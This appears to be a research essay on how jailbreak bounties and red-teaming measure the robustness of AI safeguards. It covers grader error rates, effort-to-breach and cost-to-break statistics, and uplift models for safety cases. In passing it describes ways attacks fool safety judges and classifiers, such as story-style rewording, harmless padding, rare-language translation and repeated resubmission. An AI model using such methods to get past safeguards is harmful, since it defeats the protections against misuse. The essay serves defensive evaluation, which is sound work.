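In Anthropic's 2024 bounty and its public challenge, a language model graded each answer first, and nearly everything known about how well those graders worked comes from Anthropic. Academic researchers have tested similar graders, which they call judges, by comparing their verdicts with human ratings of the same answers. These researchers did not test any company's bounty grader, and they mostly used public lists of harmful requests, few of which were about biology. The results still show how such graders go wrong and roughly how often.

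### The StrongREJECT study of 2024

Early jailbreak researchers often counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no refusal phrase, such as "I can't help with that". This test also counts answers that neither refuse nor provide what was asked for, such as a reply to a request for a sourdough recipe that only praises the idea.

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) presents a grader meant to measure how useful an answer is. A language model first judges whether the answer is a refusal, and refusals score zero. It rates other answers from one to five for specificity and again for convincingness. The grader converts both ratings to a scale from zero to one and averages them, so an answer rated four for specificity (0.75) and three for convincingness (0.5) scores 0.625.

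To test the grader, the researchers collected 1,361 answers to 60 forbidden questions, using 17 jailbreak methods on four models. One model had lost its safety training, so it gave many harmful answers. Five paid raters scored each answer, and the researchers treated the median as correct. They then compared the medians with scores from two versions of their grader and seven other graders. The table shows four of the nine graders, on a scale from zero to one.

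| Grader | Average overstatement | Average error, all answers | Average error, answers that raters found at least partly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 0.484 | 0.580 | 0.372 |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | −0.161 | 0.197 | 0.761 |
| Classifier from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests | 0.013 | 0.090 | 0.239 |
| StrongREJECT, scored by a language model | 0.012 | 0.077 | 0.196 |

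The refusal search overstated the harm by almost half the scale. StrongREJECT did far better, but its average error was about two and a half times as large on answers with some harmful content as on all answers, because useless answers are easy to mark. A bounty that passes an answer once it has half the detail of the unguarded model's answer needs a grader that is accurate in the middle of the scale, where these graders were weakest.

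Papers on jailbreaks often claimed success rates near 100%. When Souly and colleagues graded 37 methods, only two averaged more than half the maximum score against GPT-4o. Translating the question into Scots Gaelic had a published success rate of 43% against GPT-4, but when Souly's team tried it, the answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent. Part of the reason is that jailbreaks tend to make a model's answers worse, as Cunningham and colleagues later found with Claude.

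An attacker who tried every method on each question and kept the best answer would still have averaged 0.95. That figure may overstate the attacker's success a little, because picking the highest of many scores also picks some that the grader mistakenly set too high.

### From 95% agreement to a coin flip

Later studies seem to contradict one another. In *GuidedBench* (2025), two experts separately labelled 700 answers and agreed on 93.4% of them. Three language models matched the experts' labels on 88.5% to 97.1% of the answers, and one model agreed with each expert more often than the experts agreed with each other.

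*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compares six published graders on the same 730 human-labelled answers from two datasets. The best, JADES, splits each question into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each, much as Anthropic's rubric lists separate points. It matched the human labels on 92.3% of one dataset and 95.2% of the other. Graders that give one overall verdict did worse. This favours a rubric over the direct comparison of two answers that Anthropic used in its public challenge, though Mu tested no comparison-based grader.

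A grader with high accuracy can still wrongly pass many answers. In the second dataset, 73 of 330 answers were true successes, so a grader that failed everything would have been right 78% of the time. One of the overall-verdict graders, from the JailbreakBench benchmark, was right 85.5% of the time, but its precision, the share of its passes that were correct, was 64.7%. Mu's percentages imply that it passed about 85 answers, 30 of them wrongly.

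Schwinn and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, found much worse results. They compared the verdicts of four automated judges with human labels on 6,642 answers from four open-weight models under five kinds of attack. On a sample balanced so that guessing would score 50%, the judges averaged only slightly better. The HarmBench classifier was right only 45% of the time on one model's answers to undisguised requests.

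The choice of answers probably explains most of the gap. A random sample contains many obvious failures that any grader gets right, while Schwinn and colleagues labelled only answers that a StrongREJECT grader had already passed. Their sample is therefore a poor guide to a grader's overall accuracy, but it closely resembles the answers that a bounty's organisers must review after the first round of grading. A second automated grader may add very little at that stage.

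Two things limit how far this result applies to bounties. The raters marked whether the model had tried to comply, even if its information was wrong, which is a lower bar than a bounty's. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for how many of the passes were correct. It reports 1,437 harmful answers and 5,205 harmless ones, which makes 22% harmful, but gives the share as 78%. The counts fit its statement that answers became rarer as the harm rating rose. If the counts are right, the StrongREJECT grader was wrong about nearly four in five passes.

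### Disguised answers and reworded instructions

Jailbreaks often change the style of an answer as well as its content. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 labelled answers, half of them harmful, in other styles. Human raters gave the rewritten answers almost exactly the same labels. But when the answers read like stories, the HarmBench classifier missed 36% of the harmful ones, up from 12%. The miss rate of another judge, WildGuard, rose from 2% to 12%, and WildGuard missed every harmful answer when the researchers placed harmless text before and after each one. Only 50 of the answers were harmful, so each one changes these rates by two percentage points.

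In a bounty, this kind of error would mostly hurt the entrants, since role-play was among the most successful attacks in Anthropic's public challenge.

Disguising a request can also produce false passes. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, translated harmful requests into rarely used languages and tried them on three small models. A search for refusal phrases counted 96.0% of the attempts as successes, while a language model applying StrongREJECT's criteria counted 2.7%. For one of the models, 31 of 50 answers only translated the request back into English, so the refusal search was wrong to count them as successes. The researchers didn't validate the stricter grader against human labels, so the 2.7% figure may also be inaccurate.

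Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, work out what such uneven errors do to a comparison. The success rate that a grader reports, on average, is

reported rate = (share of true successes it passes × true rate) + (share of failures it passes × (1 − true rate)).

In their example, attackers truly break each of two systems half the time. The grader judges 80% of the answers from each system correctly, yet it reports a success rate of 46% for one and 60% for the other. By the formula, it must pass 76% of the true successes and 16% of the failures on the first system, compared with 90% and 30% on the second. The same problem could distort a comparison between two bounties. If entrants needed heavier disguises to beat newer classifiers, and the grader failed more of the disguised answers, the newer classifiers would look stronger than they were.

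A grader's verdicts also depend on its instructions. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) tested 12 versions of the instructions, all with the same definition of harm, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the grader. The grader marked between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's answers as harmful, depending on the version. Most of the variation came from the phrasing, and less from whether the grader had to check claims one by one or give an overall verdict.

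The rate for chemical and biological requests varied much less, by 4.3 percentage points, but that was still large relative to the average of 5.5%. Zhang had no human labels to show which wording was most accurate. An organiser can avoid this problem within a bounty by using the same grader and instructions throughout, but it remains when comparing the results with those of another company's bounty.

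Changing the model behind the grader has a similar effect. *MultiBreak* (2026) reports that two recent safety graders differed by about 30% in the success rates they gave for the same attacks on two models. Spelling out the standard may not settle such disagreements. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) reports that judges given a custom safety policy mostly still apply their own standard of harm. A rubric partly avoids this because the grader only has to check whether an answer includes specific details, such as the oven temperature, and doesn't have to decide whether the answer is dangerous.

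### Rare successes and repeated tries

Even a grader that rarely errs can produce many false passes when true successes are rare. Suppose entrants submit 1,000 answers, ten of which deserve to pass, and the grader misses 10% of the true successes and wrongly passes 1% of the failures. On average, it would pass nine true successes and about ten failures.

| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
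|---|---|---|---|
| True successes | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Failures | about 10 | about 980 | 990 |
| Total | about 19 | about 981 | 1,000 |

This grader is right about 98.9% of the time, slightly less often than one that failed every answer, and about half of its passes are false. Counting the passes as jailbreaks would give roughly twice the true number. A person can correct this by reading 19 answers, so human review of passes is worth the effort. The one true success that the grader missed is much harder to find because it is among 981 fails.

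An error rate of 1% may be too optimistic. JADES, the best grader in Mu's comparison, wrongly passed 3.9% of the failures in the dataset that excluded refusals, and by Mu's figures it missed about 8% of the successes. At those rates, it would pass about nine true successes and 39 failures among the same 1,000 submissions, so roughly four in five passes would be false.

Retries make a false pass much more likely, as in the public challenge. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, if a grader wrongly passes 1% of failures at random, someone with 50 tries at a question has a 39.5% chance of at least one false pass. With one resubmission allowed, as in most of Anthropic's 2024 bounty, the chance is about 2%.

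Requiring entrants to pass eight questions only partly protects against false passes. An entrant with no real successes and 50 tries at each question would have about a 1 in 1,700 chance of passing all eight by luck. With 300 tries per question, the chance rises to about 67%. Someone who has honestly passed seven questions needs luck on only one.

Real grader errors are probably less random than this, so an entrant who finds a weakness can exploit it much faster, and one who doesn't may never get a false pass.

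Retries can also produce real successes. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2, a small model from 2023, 50 harmful requests with no jailbreak. None succeeded on a single try. After 100 tries each, the stricter grader found at least one success for half the requests, and one of the researchers, reading the answers informally, put the figure at about 42%. The grader therefore has to distinguish rare real successes from rare false passes, and the number of tries doesn't help.

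If a grader has a 10% chance of failing a good answer, a second try cuts that chance to 1%, unless something in the answer makes the grader fail it every time. Researchers who publish attacks have good reason to worry about false passes, which inflate their results. In a bounty, repeated false fails deserve at least as much attention, because they make the guarded system look stronger than it is and are less likely to be noticed.

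### Remedies for grader error

The most dependable remedy is to have experts review the answers an automated grader passes, although experts also disagree. The two experts in *GuidedBench* labeled about 46 of the 700 answers differently. The cost is manageable if reviewers read only the passes. Souly and colleagues paid $2,500 for five ratings of each of their 1,361 answers, but they had chosen questions that someone with internet access could answer within an hour. A weapons question needs a specialist, ideally one who doesn't know which system produced the answer.

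Combining several automated graders doesn't remove the need for human review, though disagreement between them can help flag answers for it. *Style Over Substance* (2026) found that adding a single harmless sentence changed some judges' verdicts at rates of 8% to 20%, and it recommends majority votes and rubrics that look only at content. Its data support the rubrics, since the shortest content-only rubric was the hardest to game. Votes look less promising, because Schwinn and colleagues found no clear link with human ratings even after averaging the scores of four judges. On some requests the judges were almost unanimous and wrong. Three of the four were right 51% to 59% of the time overall, but each was right about only 17% to 30% of the answers that all the others had misjudged.

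A grader without refusal training should avoid the grader refusals that Anthropic found in its public challenge. Mu used an "uncensored" model for this reason but didn't test it against an ordinary one, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Outside researchers also risk losing access to commercial graders, since Schwinn and colleagues found that sending commercial models harmful material to judge often got accounts suspended.

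Rerunning the grader and taking the majority verdict reduces random errors, but not mistakes the grader makes every time. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) found that five judges changed their verdict on the same input 0.7% to 6.8% of the time, even with the randomness setting at zero. If all errors were random, taking the majority of three runs would cut a 1% rate of false passes to about 0.03%, and a 10% rate of misses to about 2.8%.

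Schwinn and colleagues found it more reliable to collect several passing answers for each request than to stop at the first. A bounty could ask entrants to produce a passing answer to each question three times. That would also test whether the jailbreak works reliably, which is part of Anthropic's definition of a universal jailbreak.

Organisers can check the logs for problems that no grader could catch, such as invented transcripts or the interface bug in the public challenge. They can also use the logs to regrade old submissions with a better grader. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that many measurement problems are impractical to fix afterwards without very detailed records. They also recommend publishing a grader's error rates separately for each system and attack method, which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have done for a bounty.

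Appeals are the best remedy for false fails, because the entrant is most likely to notice that the grader has rejected a good answer. In the worked example, the entrant could point reviewers to the one successful answer among the 981 that the grader failed. Entrants might appeal against every fail, so an organiser would need a limit, perhaps two appeals each. There seem to be no published figures on how often appeals in jailbreak bounties change the ruling.

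## What effort figures can show about robustness

The hours spent on an attack mean little without the success criterion the attack had to meet. The table lists both for each programme, along with the grader and the source of the effort figure.

| Programme | Test for a universal jailbreak | Grader | Effort, and its source | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 bounty | All ten questions at half the unguarded model's detail | Claude with a rubric | 4,720 hours, from logs fitted to a survey | None, after Anthropic discounted one |
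| Anthropic, February 2025 challenge | All eight questions with one method | Claude comparing two answers, then staff | About 3,700 hours by 339 people, method unpublished | One, and one borderline |
| Anthropic, last-generation classifiers | All eight questions at half detail | Language model with a rubric | 695,000 queries, from logs | Four |
| Anthropic, exchange classifier | All eight questions at half detail | Language model with a rubric | 226,000 queries, from logs | One |
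| Anthropic, two-stage system | All eight questions at similar detail | Language model with a rubric | 569,000 queries, from logs | None in the bounty, some by outside experts |
| Anthropic, production system | All eight questions at half detail | Language model with a rubric | 198,000 queries and 1,736 hours, from logs | None |
| OpenAI, biology bounties | All ten questions, later five, with one prompt | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |
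| UK AI Security Institute, 2025 | Works across a range of malicious requests | Rate at which the model complied | 10 minutes and over 7 hours, as the testers reported | At least one for every system tested |
| UK AI Security Institute, GPT-5.5 | Every hacking query that OpenAI supplied | Unpublished | Six hours, as the testers reported | One |

Only two pairs of rows allow a fairly direct comparison. Anthropic kept its rules nearly constant between the last-generation and exchange classifiers, and between the two-stage and production systems. However, too few attacks succeeded to rank the systems within either pair with confidence.

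The hours from the 2024 bounty and the production system are not directly comparable, even though both come from logs. The 2024 entrants had to get answers to ten questions instead of eight, and they faced a prototype that refused 44% of ordinary traffic, against 0.05% for the production system. Anthropic also fitted the length of its time intervals to a survey for the 2024 bounty but used five-minute intervals for the production system.

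The 3,700-hour figure from February 2025 excludes the time of everyone who failed the first question. The AI Security Institute's times are for an expert, or perhaps a small team, with access that no bounty entrant had. The institute's seven hours and the bounty's 4,720 hours therefore measure different things.

### What a clean record rules out

A bounty with no winner still sets a limit on how easy the system can be to break. If every hour of anyone's work has the same small chance of producing a universal jailbreak, at a rate of λ successes an hour, the chance of no success in T hours is e^(−λT). This falls to 5% when λT is about 3. For the 2024 bounty, T was 4,720 hours, and dividing by 3 gives about 1,570. If attackers could find a universal jailbreak at least once every 1,570 hours on average, the bounty had at least a 95% chance of producing one.

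| Hours with no success | Highest rate that remains plausible |
|---|---|
| 3,242 (bottom of the 2024 range) | One per 1,080 hours |
| 4,720 (2024 mean estimate) | One per 1,570 hours |
| 7,417 (top of the 2024 range) | One per 2,470 hours |
| 1,736 (production system) | One per 580 hours |

Each rate is an upper limit, and the true rate could be far lower. Cunningham and colleagues found the production system the most robust of the four they compared, but entrants spent fewer hours on it than on the prototype, so its clean record is weaker evidence of a low rate than the prototype's.

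A bounty can end with no winner even if people can break the system. In the February 2025 challenge, entrants found one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 counted hours. At that rate, a 4,720-hour bounty would end with no winner about 28% of the time. At one per 10,000 hours, which is closer to the rate when everyone who tried the challenge is counted, it would do so about 62% of the time. The two systems differed, so they may not have been equally strong, but one winner in February 2025 and none in 2024 is weak evidence that they weren't.

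The limit also depends on the definition of success. If Anthropic had counted the 2024 report that succeeded through a deployment fault, the highest plausible rate would rise to about one per 1,000 hours. If it had counted each of the nine reports that obtained answers to at least seven questions at half detail, the observed rate would be one per 520 hours.

The weakest assumption is that every hour was equally likely to produce a universal jailbreak. Many of the 183 active participants in 2024 may have had no real prospect of finding one. If only 100 of the 4,720 hours came from people able to succeed, the limit would be one per 33 hours of capable work. Nobody knows how many hours actually came from such people. Anthropic screened applicants for skill, but by having a language model score their written answers.

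Adding together different people's hours can also be misleading. The person who found the one universal jailbreak in the exchange classifier reported spending 100 hours on it. If every capable person needs about that long, a thousand more people like the active participants in 2024, who averaged 26 hours each, would probably have added 26,000 hours and no jailbreak. Ten capable people working 472 hours each would account for the same 4,720 hours and might all have succeeded.

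Counting people avoids this problem but introduces others. None of the 183 participants in the 2024 bounty won, so the share of similar people who could win under the same conditions is probably below 1.6% (3 divided by 183). In February, there was one winning entry among 339 counted participants, or about 0.3%. At that rate, the 2024 bounty would still have had a 58% chance of ending without a winner.

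### Conditions that help or hinder attackers

Several features of the bounties made attacks easier than they would be on a public product. Entrants had feedback from the grader and, in February 2025, a fixed target. Anthropic explained the system to entrants in 2024, and nobody reports that it banned anyone for setting off alarms. A long period without a successful attack is therefore stronger evidence of robustness than it would be if attackers had lacked these advantages.

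Other features weakened the attackers, including the size of the prize. If an hour of work has a 1 in 3,700 chance of winning $15,000, the top prize in 2024, it earns about $4 on average, or about $9.50 if the prize is $35,000. Payments for partial jailbreaks raised these amounts, but a specialist who could charge $100 an hour elsewhere would enter for the $15,000 prize only if they expected to win it within about 150 hours. A bounty therefore tends to miss people who could break the system but would need several hundred hours, and their results would be the most informative about a strong system.

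Entrants in 2024 also earned nothing extra for answers that gave more than half the unguarded model's detail. Anthropic scored applicants for ethics as well as skill, which is sensible when handing out dangerous questions, but real attackers aren't screened this way. Non-disclosure agreements stop entrants from building on one another's work in public, which attackers on the open internet do all the time.

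Nobody has measured the size of these effects, so it would be wrong to assume that they cancel out. The only direct check comes from the two-stage system, in which bounty entrants found no universal jailbreak but experts working outside the bounty did. In that case, the conditions that held entrants back outweighed those that helped them.

A high false-positive rate also adds hours to the effort estimate, especially for entrants who escalate gradually. If a filter refused 44% of harmless messages at random, a harmless four-message conversation would avoid a refusal about 10% of the time. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, it would avoid one 99.8% of the time. Real refusals aren't random, and an entrant can start again, but each new start takes time that the log-based estimate counts as attacking. This kind of robustness would make the model less useful to customers, because the same filter interrupts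 their conversations too.

### Effort to breach

Computer scientists faced these difficulties long before chatbots. Engineers measure a machine's reliability by how long it runs before it fails, and Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues asked in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (1993) whether security could be measured similarly. The official ratings of the time graded computer systems by the safeguards built into them, but a higher grade didn't guarantee better resistance to attack in use.

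Littlewood and colleagues saw that time couldn't play the same role in security, because a system that nobody attacks can run forever without a breach. They proposed measuring attackers' effort instead. Each system would have an effort-to-breach distribution, giving the chance that an attack succeeds by the time the attacker has put in a given amount of effort. One could use it to calculate the average effort before the next breach, or the chance of withstanding an attack of a given size. Predicting how many months a system would last would also require knowing how much effort attackers make each month. The "five days" of the February 2025 challenge is hard to interpret because it combines the effort needed for a breach with the rate at which attackers put in that effort.

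The bounties' published figures don't give such a distribution. Suppose five people attack a system. One succeeds after 30 hours, and the others give up after 10, 20, 50 and 90 hours. The time to success is 30 hours and the group's total effort per success is 200 hours, but neither figure is the chance that someone who works for 30 hours will break in. Three people worked at least that long and one of them succeeded at 30 hours, so the best estimate is one in three. The two who gave up earlier count only for the hours they worked, since they might have succeeded later. Anthropic has the logs to plot the chance of success against hours worked for each of its programmes, but it has published only totals and the times of successful attacks.

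Effort has no natural unit, which is the main objection to the theory. Littlewood and colleagues wanted effort to cover money, elapsed time, and the attacker's experience and ability. They pointed out that an attacker can learn on a different system, and that a bribe costs money but takes almost no time. Jailbreaking has the same problem. Pliny began the February challenge with a modified version of an old template, so his hours on the site don't include the work that went into the original.

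The researchers called their proposal tentative and soon tested it in practice. *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993) described a pilot experiment in gathering the necessary data, and *Towards operational measures of computer security* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1995) described two experiments on the problems of measuring attackers' effort and reward.

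Littlewood and colleagues also advised researchers to start with systems that needed only modest security, because only those would suffer enough breaches to study. Attempts to demonstrate extremely high reliability in software had been notably unsuccessful. It is difficult because a strong claim requires a very long record without failures. To claim with 95% confidence that a universal jailbreak takes more than 10,000 hours on average, a company would need about 30,000 hours of attack without a success, more than six times the 2024 estimate. That would cost close to $600,000 at the rate Anthropic paid per estimated hour in 2024, and the result would still depend on every hour being alike. Cunningham and colleagues instead counted less serious attacks, which gave them more events.

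### The price of a break

Money is a more convenient unit than effort. In *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, Schechter (2002) proposed measuring a system's security by its "cost to break", the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability. A crowd's total hours don't measure this cost, because the total can be very large even when one person in the crowd could break the system in an afternoon.

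Schechter wanted software companies to find the cost to break their systems by offering rewards. If someone reports a flaw for $20,000, a criminal could presumably have bought it for the same price, so the cost to break is at most $20,000. To set a lower limit, a company would pay for and repair every separate flaw until the reports stopped. It could then claim that breaking the system costs at least the amount of the reward. Schechter suggested raising the reward gradually. The person who can find a flaw most cheaply can't wait long for a higher reward, because someone else may report it first.

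On this reasoning, the February 2025 classifiers cost at most $20,000 to break and the exchange classifier at most $25,000. The 2024 prototype would have cost at least $15,000, and the two-stage system at least $35,000.

The two upper limits are fairly sound, but the lower limits assume a much more open market than any of these bounties provided. A person able to break the system cheaply has to hear about the bounty, be admitted, accept the terms and finish before it closes. Anthropic invited 405 people in 2024 and gave them about two months. They also bore the risk of failure. If each attempt costs $10,000 of work and has a one in three chance of success, the prize has to exceed $30,000 for an attempt to be profitable on average. Where only the first winner gets the main prize, as in OpenAI's first three rounds, an entrant must also allow for the chance that someone else finishes sooner.

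Schechter also foresaw that a finder might sell the same flaw to several buyers, each paying less than the reward. Ten buyers paying $5,000 each bring in more than a single $35,000 prize, and a jailbreak is easy to sell many times. He proposed letting people report flaws anonymously, so that any buyer could turn in the flaw and collect the reward. Companies that vet entrants and bind them to non-disclosure agreements can't easily allow anonymous reports.

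The lower limit also holds only while the company has fixed every flaw it knows about, which is difficult because a small variation can revive a jailbreak. In July 2026 OpenAI doubled its main prize to $50,000, which resembles Schechter's rising reward, but outsiders can't derive either limit from the change because OpenAI hasn't said whether anyone won at $25,000.

Even an accurate cost to break a system wouldn't measure its risk. *Quantitative Approaches to Software Security & Information Privacy* (Greenstadt, Malan and colleagues, 2005) calls the expected cost of finding a vulnerability a program's "security strength" and distinguishes it from security risk, which also depends on the number of potential adversaries. If one person in 10,000 could find a universal jailbreak with a few weeks' work, a bounty with 183 active participants would have about a 98% chance of including no such person.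 A service with a million users would have about a hundred of them, though few would want to try.

### Finding a jailbreak and copying one

Red-teamer hours measure the effort of finding a jailbreak. Once someone has found and shared it, the next person may need only a few minutes to use it. If a jailbreak takes 100 hours to find and a thousand people use it, the search averages six minutes per user.

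Schechter limited his example in the same way. He wrote that a system that costs $1,000 to break can protect $100, as long as the thief can't spread the cost over ten or more thefts. Schechter and Smith's *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?* studies the economics of thieves who use a single vulnerability against many organisations that have installed the same software. A chatbot is an even more uniform target, because every customer uses the same few models behind the same classifiers.

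A company can fix a hosted model for everybody at once, whereas a fix to software that customers install themselves may have to wait for thousands of organisations to update. The value of a jailbreak to an attacker therefore depends on how long it keeps working. If a jailbreak takes 100 hours to find and works for one day, the attacker spends 100 hours per day of access. If the company takes 50 days to close the gap, that falls to two hours. Slower repairs can cancel the benefit of a classifier that is much harder to break.

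How easily a universal jailbreak can spread also depends on how the term is defined. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a procedure, automatic or trivial for a person to carry out, that turns any question into a prompt and gets the answer an unrestricted model would give. Anyone can reuse such a procedure. Anthropic, however, accepts strategies that may need skill to apply, as Hunter Senft-Grupp's borderline method did in February 2025, so a novice who received one might get little out of it. A company could measure this by giving a winning method to a few people with no jailbreaking experience and timing them, but no bounty organiser reports having done so.

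### From answers to risk

Companies use effort figures to argue that a model is safe enough to release. Anthropic's 2025 paper contains a simple version of this argument, the 50-step calculation that compares the best participant's partial jailbreak with the unguarded model.

Sharma and colleagues give three reasons why this probably overstates what attackers can do: participants had feedback on their answers, the rubric gave some answers more credit than they deserved, and the figures describe the best of more than a hundred participants. The researchers drew error bars by running the calculation many times at random, and they acknowledge that these leave out any error in the model itself.

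The largest such error is probably the assumption that each step allows only one try, which Sharma and colleagues acknowledge. To calculate how much this matters, we can keep all their other numbers and suppose that the guarded model's answer for a given step has the same quality every time, so that a step with a half-detailed answer succeeds on half of the tries.

| Tries allowed at each step | Finishes with the unguarded model | Finishes with the partial jailbreak | Reduction |
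|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% | 0.0002% | about 36,000-fold |
| 2 | 88% | 0.5% | about 190-fold |
| 3 | 99% | 7.7% | 13-fold |
| 4 | nearly 100% | 28% | 3.5-fold |

With three tries at each step, the person with the partial jailbreak does as well as someone with the unguarded model and one try at each. Most of the protection in the original calculation comes from the person not being able to repeat a step.

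Whether people can repeat a step depends on the project. A baker whose dough hasn't risen knows that something went wrong with the starter or the temperature and can try again the next day. But if a mistake at step 3 only shows at step 40, the baker may not know which step to repeat, and the one-try figures are more accurate. Repeats also take time and materials, which the calculation doesn't count, so the safeguard's real benefit might be that the project takes three times as long and some people give up.

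The hours spent on the bounty also affect the calculation only through the best participant's score, which might have been higher with another month. An attacker who keeps working would presumably turn some half-detailed answers into full ones. If the share of fully answered steps rose from 60% to 90%, the chance of success at each step would be 0.905, and someone with one try per step would finish 0.7% of the time, more than 3,000 times as often as with 60%.

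### From hours to risk

Clymer and colleagues, who include staff of the UK AI Security Institute, centre their argument on time. Their example is a safety case in which an invented developer has to show that its system's risk stays below a stated threshold. They say the results of large red-teaming exercises are hard to connect to real decisions, and they set out a procedure for connecting them.

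Experts first write a set of requests that represents what a malicious novice would need. Red-teamers then try to get them answered, and the developer scores each answer from zero (no help) to one (as helpful as the unguarded model). Each red-teamer's results form a curve of requests fulfilled against hours spent. These curves are close to what Littlewood and colleagues had in mind.

Bans would interrupt the red-teamers too often, so the developer leaves their accounts open and tells them when it would have banned one. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and experts adjust that figure for illegal methods the team can't try. The developer adds this time to the curves. If an attack took 40 hours and would have led to twelve bans, and each new account takes five hours to obtain, the attack counts as 100 hours. OpenAI switched off bans for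 the UK testers, and it could have used this method to report a time that accounted for bans.

The next part of the procedure, which Clymer and colleagues call the uplift model, converts time into risk. It rests on the equation

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here r is the number of requests a person has had answered, Q is the number they would make per day with an unguarded model, and E(r) is the extra time they spend evading safeguards. The functions p_pre and p_post give the chance of success after a certain time with the unguarded and guarded models, respectively. In words, a person with a guarded model makes the same progress as one with an unguarded model but takes longer.

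Suppose 100 people set out to bake a perfect sourdough loaf. Anyone who gets 100 questions answered has a 50% chance of succeeding, and anyone who stops earlier fails. A model without safeguards answers five questions a day, so getting 100 answers takes 20 days. Evading safeguards adds 30 days. Learning from books alone takes 80 days.

| | Days needed | People who keep going that long | Successes |
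|---|---|---|---|
| Unguarded model | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Guarded model | 50 | 10 | 5 |
| No model | 80 | 4 | 2 |

The guarded model adds three successes to the two that would happen anyway, and the unguarded one adds 18. In the full version, the developer replaces these single points with smooth curves and multiplies the result by the number of attempts a year and the damage from each success. The published formula for the risk with no model contains the unguarded model's success curve, which seems to be a mistake. Taken literally, the formula would make the guarded model appear to reduce risk below the level with no AI.

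The third column matters as much as the red-teaming. If 30 of the 100 people were willing to keep going for 50 days, the guarded model would add 13 successes instead of three, even with the same safeguards and red-team results. Bounties can provide an estimate of the 30 extra days, but they give no information about how long malicious novices persist, which Clymer and colleagues would ask experts to estimate.

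They list six assumptions behind the calculation and say plainly that some are false, though in their view a developer can make all of them conservative:

- A novice needs at least two weeks of work to cause large-scale harm.
- The same number of attempts happens each year, spread evenly.
- The attempts are independent of one another.
- The AI model changes the risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes.
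- Novices ask a guarded model the same questions, in the same order, as they would ask an unguarded one.
- Novices get a fixed number of requests answered each day and wouldn't benefit much from more.

A developer can handle the last assumption by choosing a daily number that is surely too high. The independence assumption is harder to correct for, since one published jailbreak helps every attempt at once. The assumption about time also leaves out effects that could go either way. Fear of being reported to the police might stop people who have plenty of time, and a disguised answer might contain mistakes that extra time wouldn't fix if the person can't recognise them.

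Clymer and colleagues deal with shared jailbreaks by simulating a case in which the safeguards suddenly stop working for everyone. Risk rises quickly before levelling off, and it crosses the developer's threshold after three months. The developer has promised to correct a dangerous deployment within a month of identifying the risk, so it appears to have time to spare.

The three months, however, begin when the jailbreak starts to circulate, while the one month begins when the developer notices it. If a jailbreak circulates privately for more than two months, the developer will be too late even if it keeps its promise. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't attract new attempts. The three months come from example settings, so a real developer would have to work out its own margin. Anthropic's fixes took longer than it had hoped, which suggests that a one-month promise isn't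 easy to keep.

Bounties could supply part of the evidence for such a case, and Clymer and colleagues suggest running one continuously after release. But they ask for more than the bounties have provided. Their red team also includes contractors chosen for technical skill, who earn a wage and a bonus and own no shares in the company. The developer drops contractors who do much worse than the others. Red-teamers may search the internet and buy jailbreaks on black markets, as a novice could. They may submit an answer to the grader at most once every five minutes. At that rate, submitting 300 bad answers in the hope that one passes by luck would take 25 hours, so the limit removes much of the benefit of repeated tries.

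If novices work alone, it is reasonable to require only that the red-teamers be more competent, on average, than the novices they stand in for. But a novice who can buy a jailbreak benefits from the seller's skill, so the red-teamers should then be compared with the best attacker willing to sell one.

Clymer and colleagues describe their uplift model as a toy model with highly uncertain settings. They also warn that too many cautious assumptions would raise false alarms and burden developers unnecessarily. The method doesn't suit harms that need only a few answers or that can happen within days, because the developer would have no time to react. This excludes much of hacking, where one working exploit may be enough, so the six-hour figure for GPT-5.5's hacking safeguards can't be used in this calculation.

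### What a figure needs before anyone can interpret it

An outsider can't weigh an effort figure without knowing how the organisers produced it. A useful report would include:

- the guarded model and classifiers, with false-positive rates on ordinary traffic and on harmless questions in the same field;
- the number of questions, the detail required and how much a method may change between questions, with counts of attacks that answered six, seven or eight of them;
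- the grader's rates of false passes and false fails, the number of submissions allowed and whether experts read the passes;
- the number of attackers, their experience, their pay and what they knew about the system;
- hours for each attacker, including those who gave up, with the method of estimation and the share of automated queries;
- the number of bans each successful attack would have caused;
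- the time a novice needs to use a successful method, and the time the company took to block it;
- successful attacks by anyone outside the programme.

None of these items would reveal a forbidden question or a working prompt. For a bounty on a classifier that guards sourdough recipes, the entry might record that 60 people worked for a total of 2,000 hours on a system that refuses 0.1% of ordinary requests and 2% of harmless cookery questions. It might also record that two people got all eight questions answered at half the unguarded model's detail, one after 45 hours and the other after 110, and that a baker confirmed the answers. The first would have lost nine accounts and the second 31. Beginners given the written methods got the same answers in 20 minutes, and the company blocked both methods within six days. If the entry added that 15 people had worked for at least 45 hours, a reader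 could work out that about one in 15 of those who persisted that long had broken the system by then.
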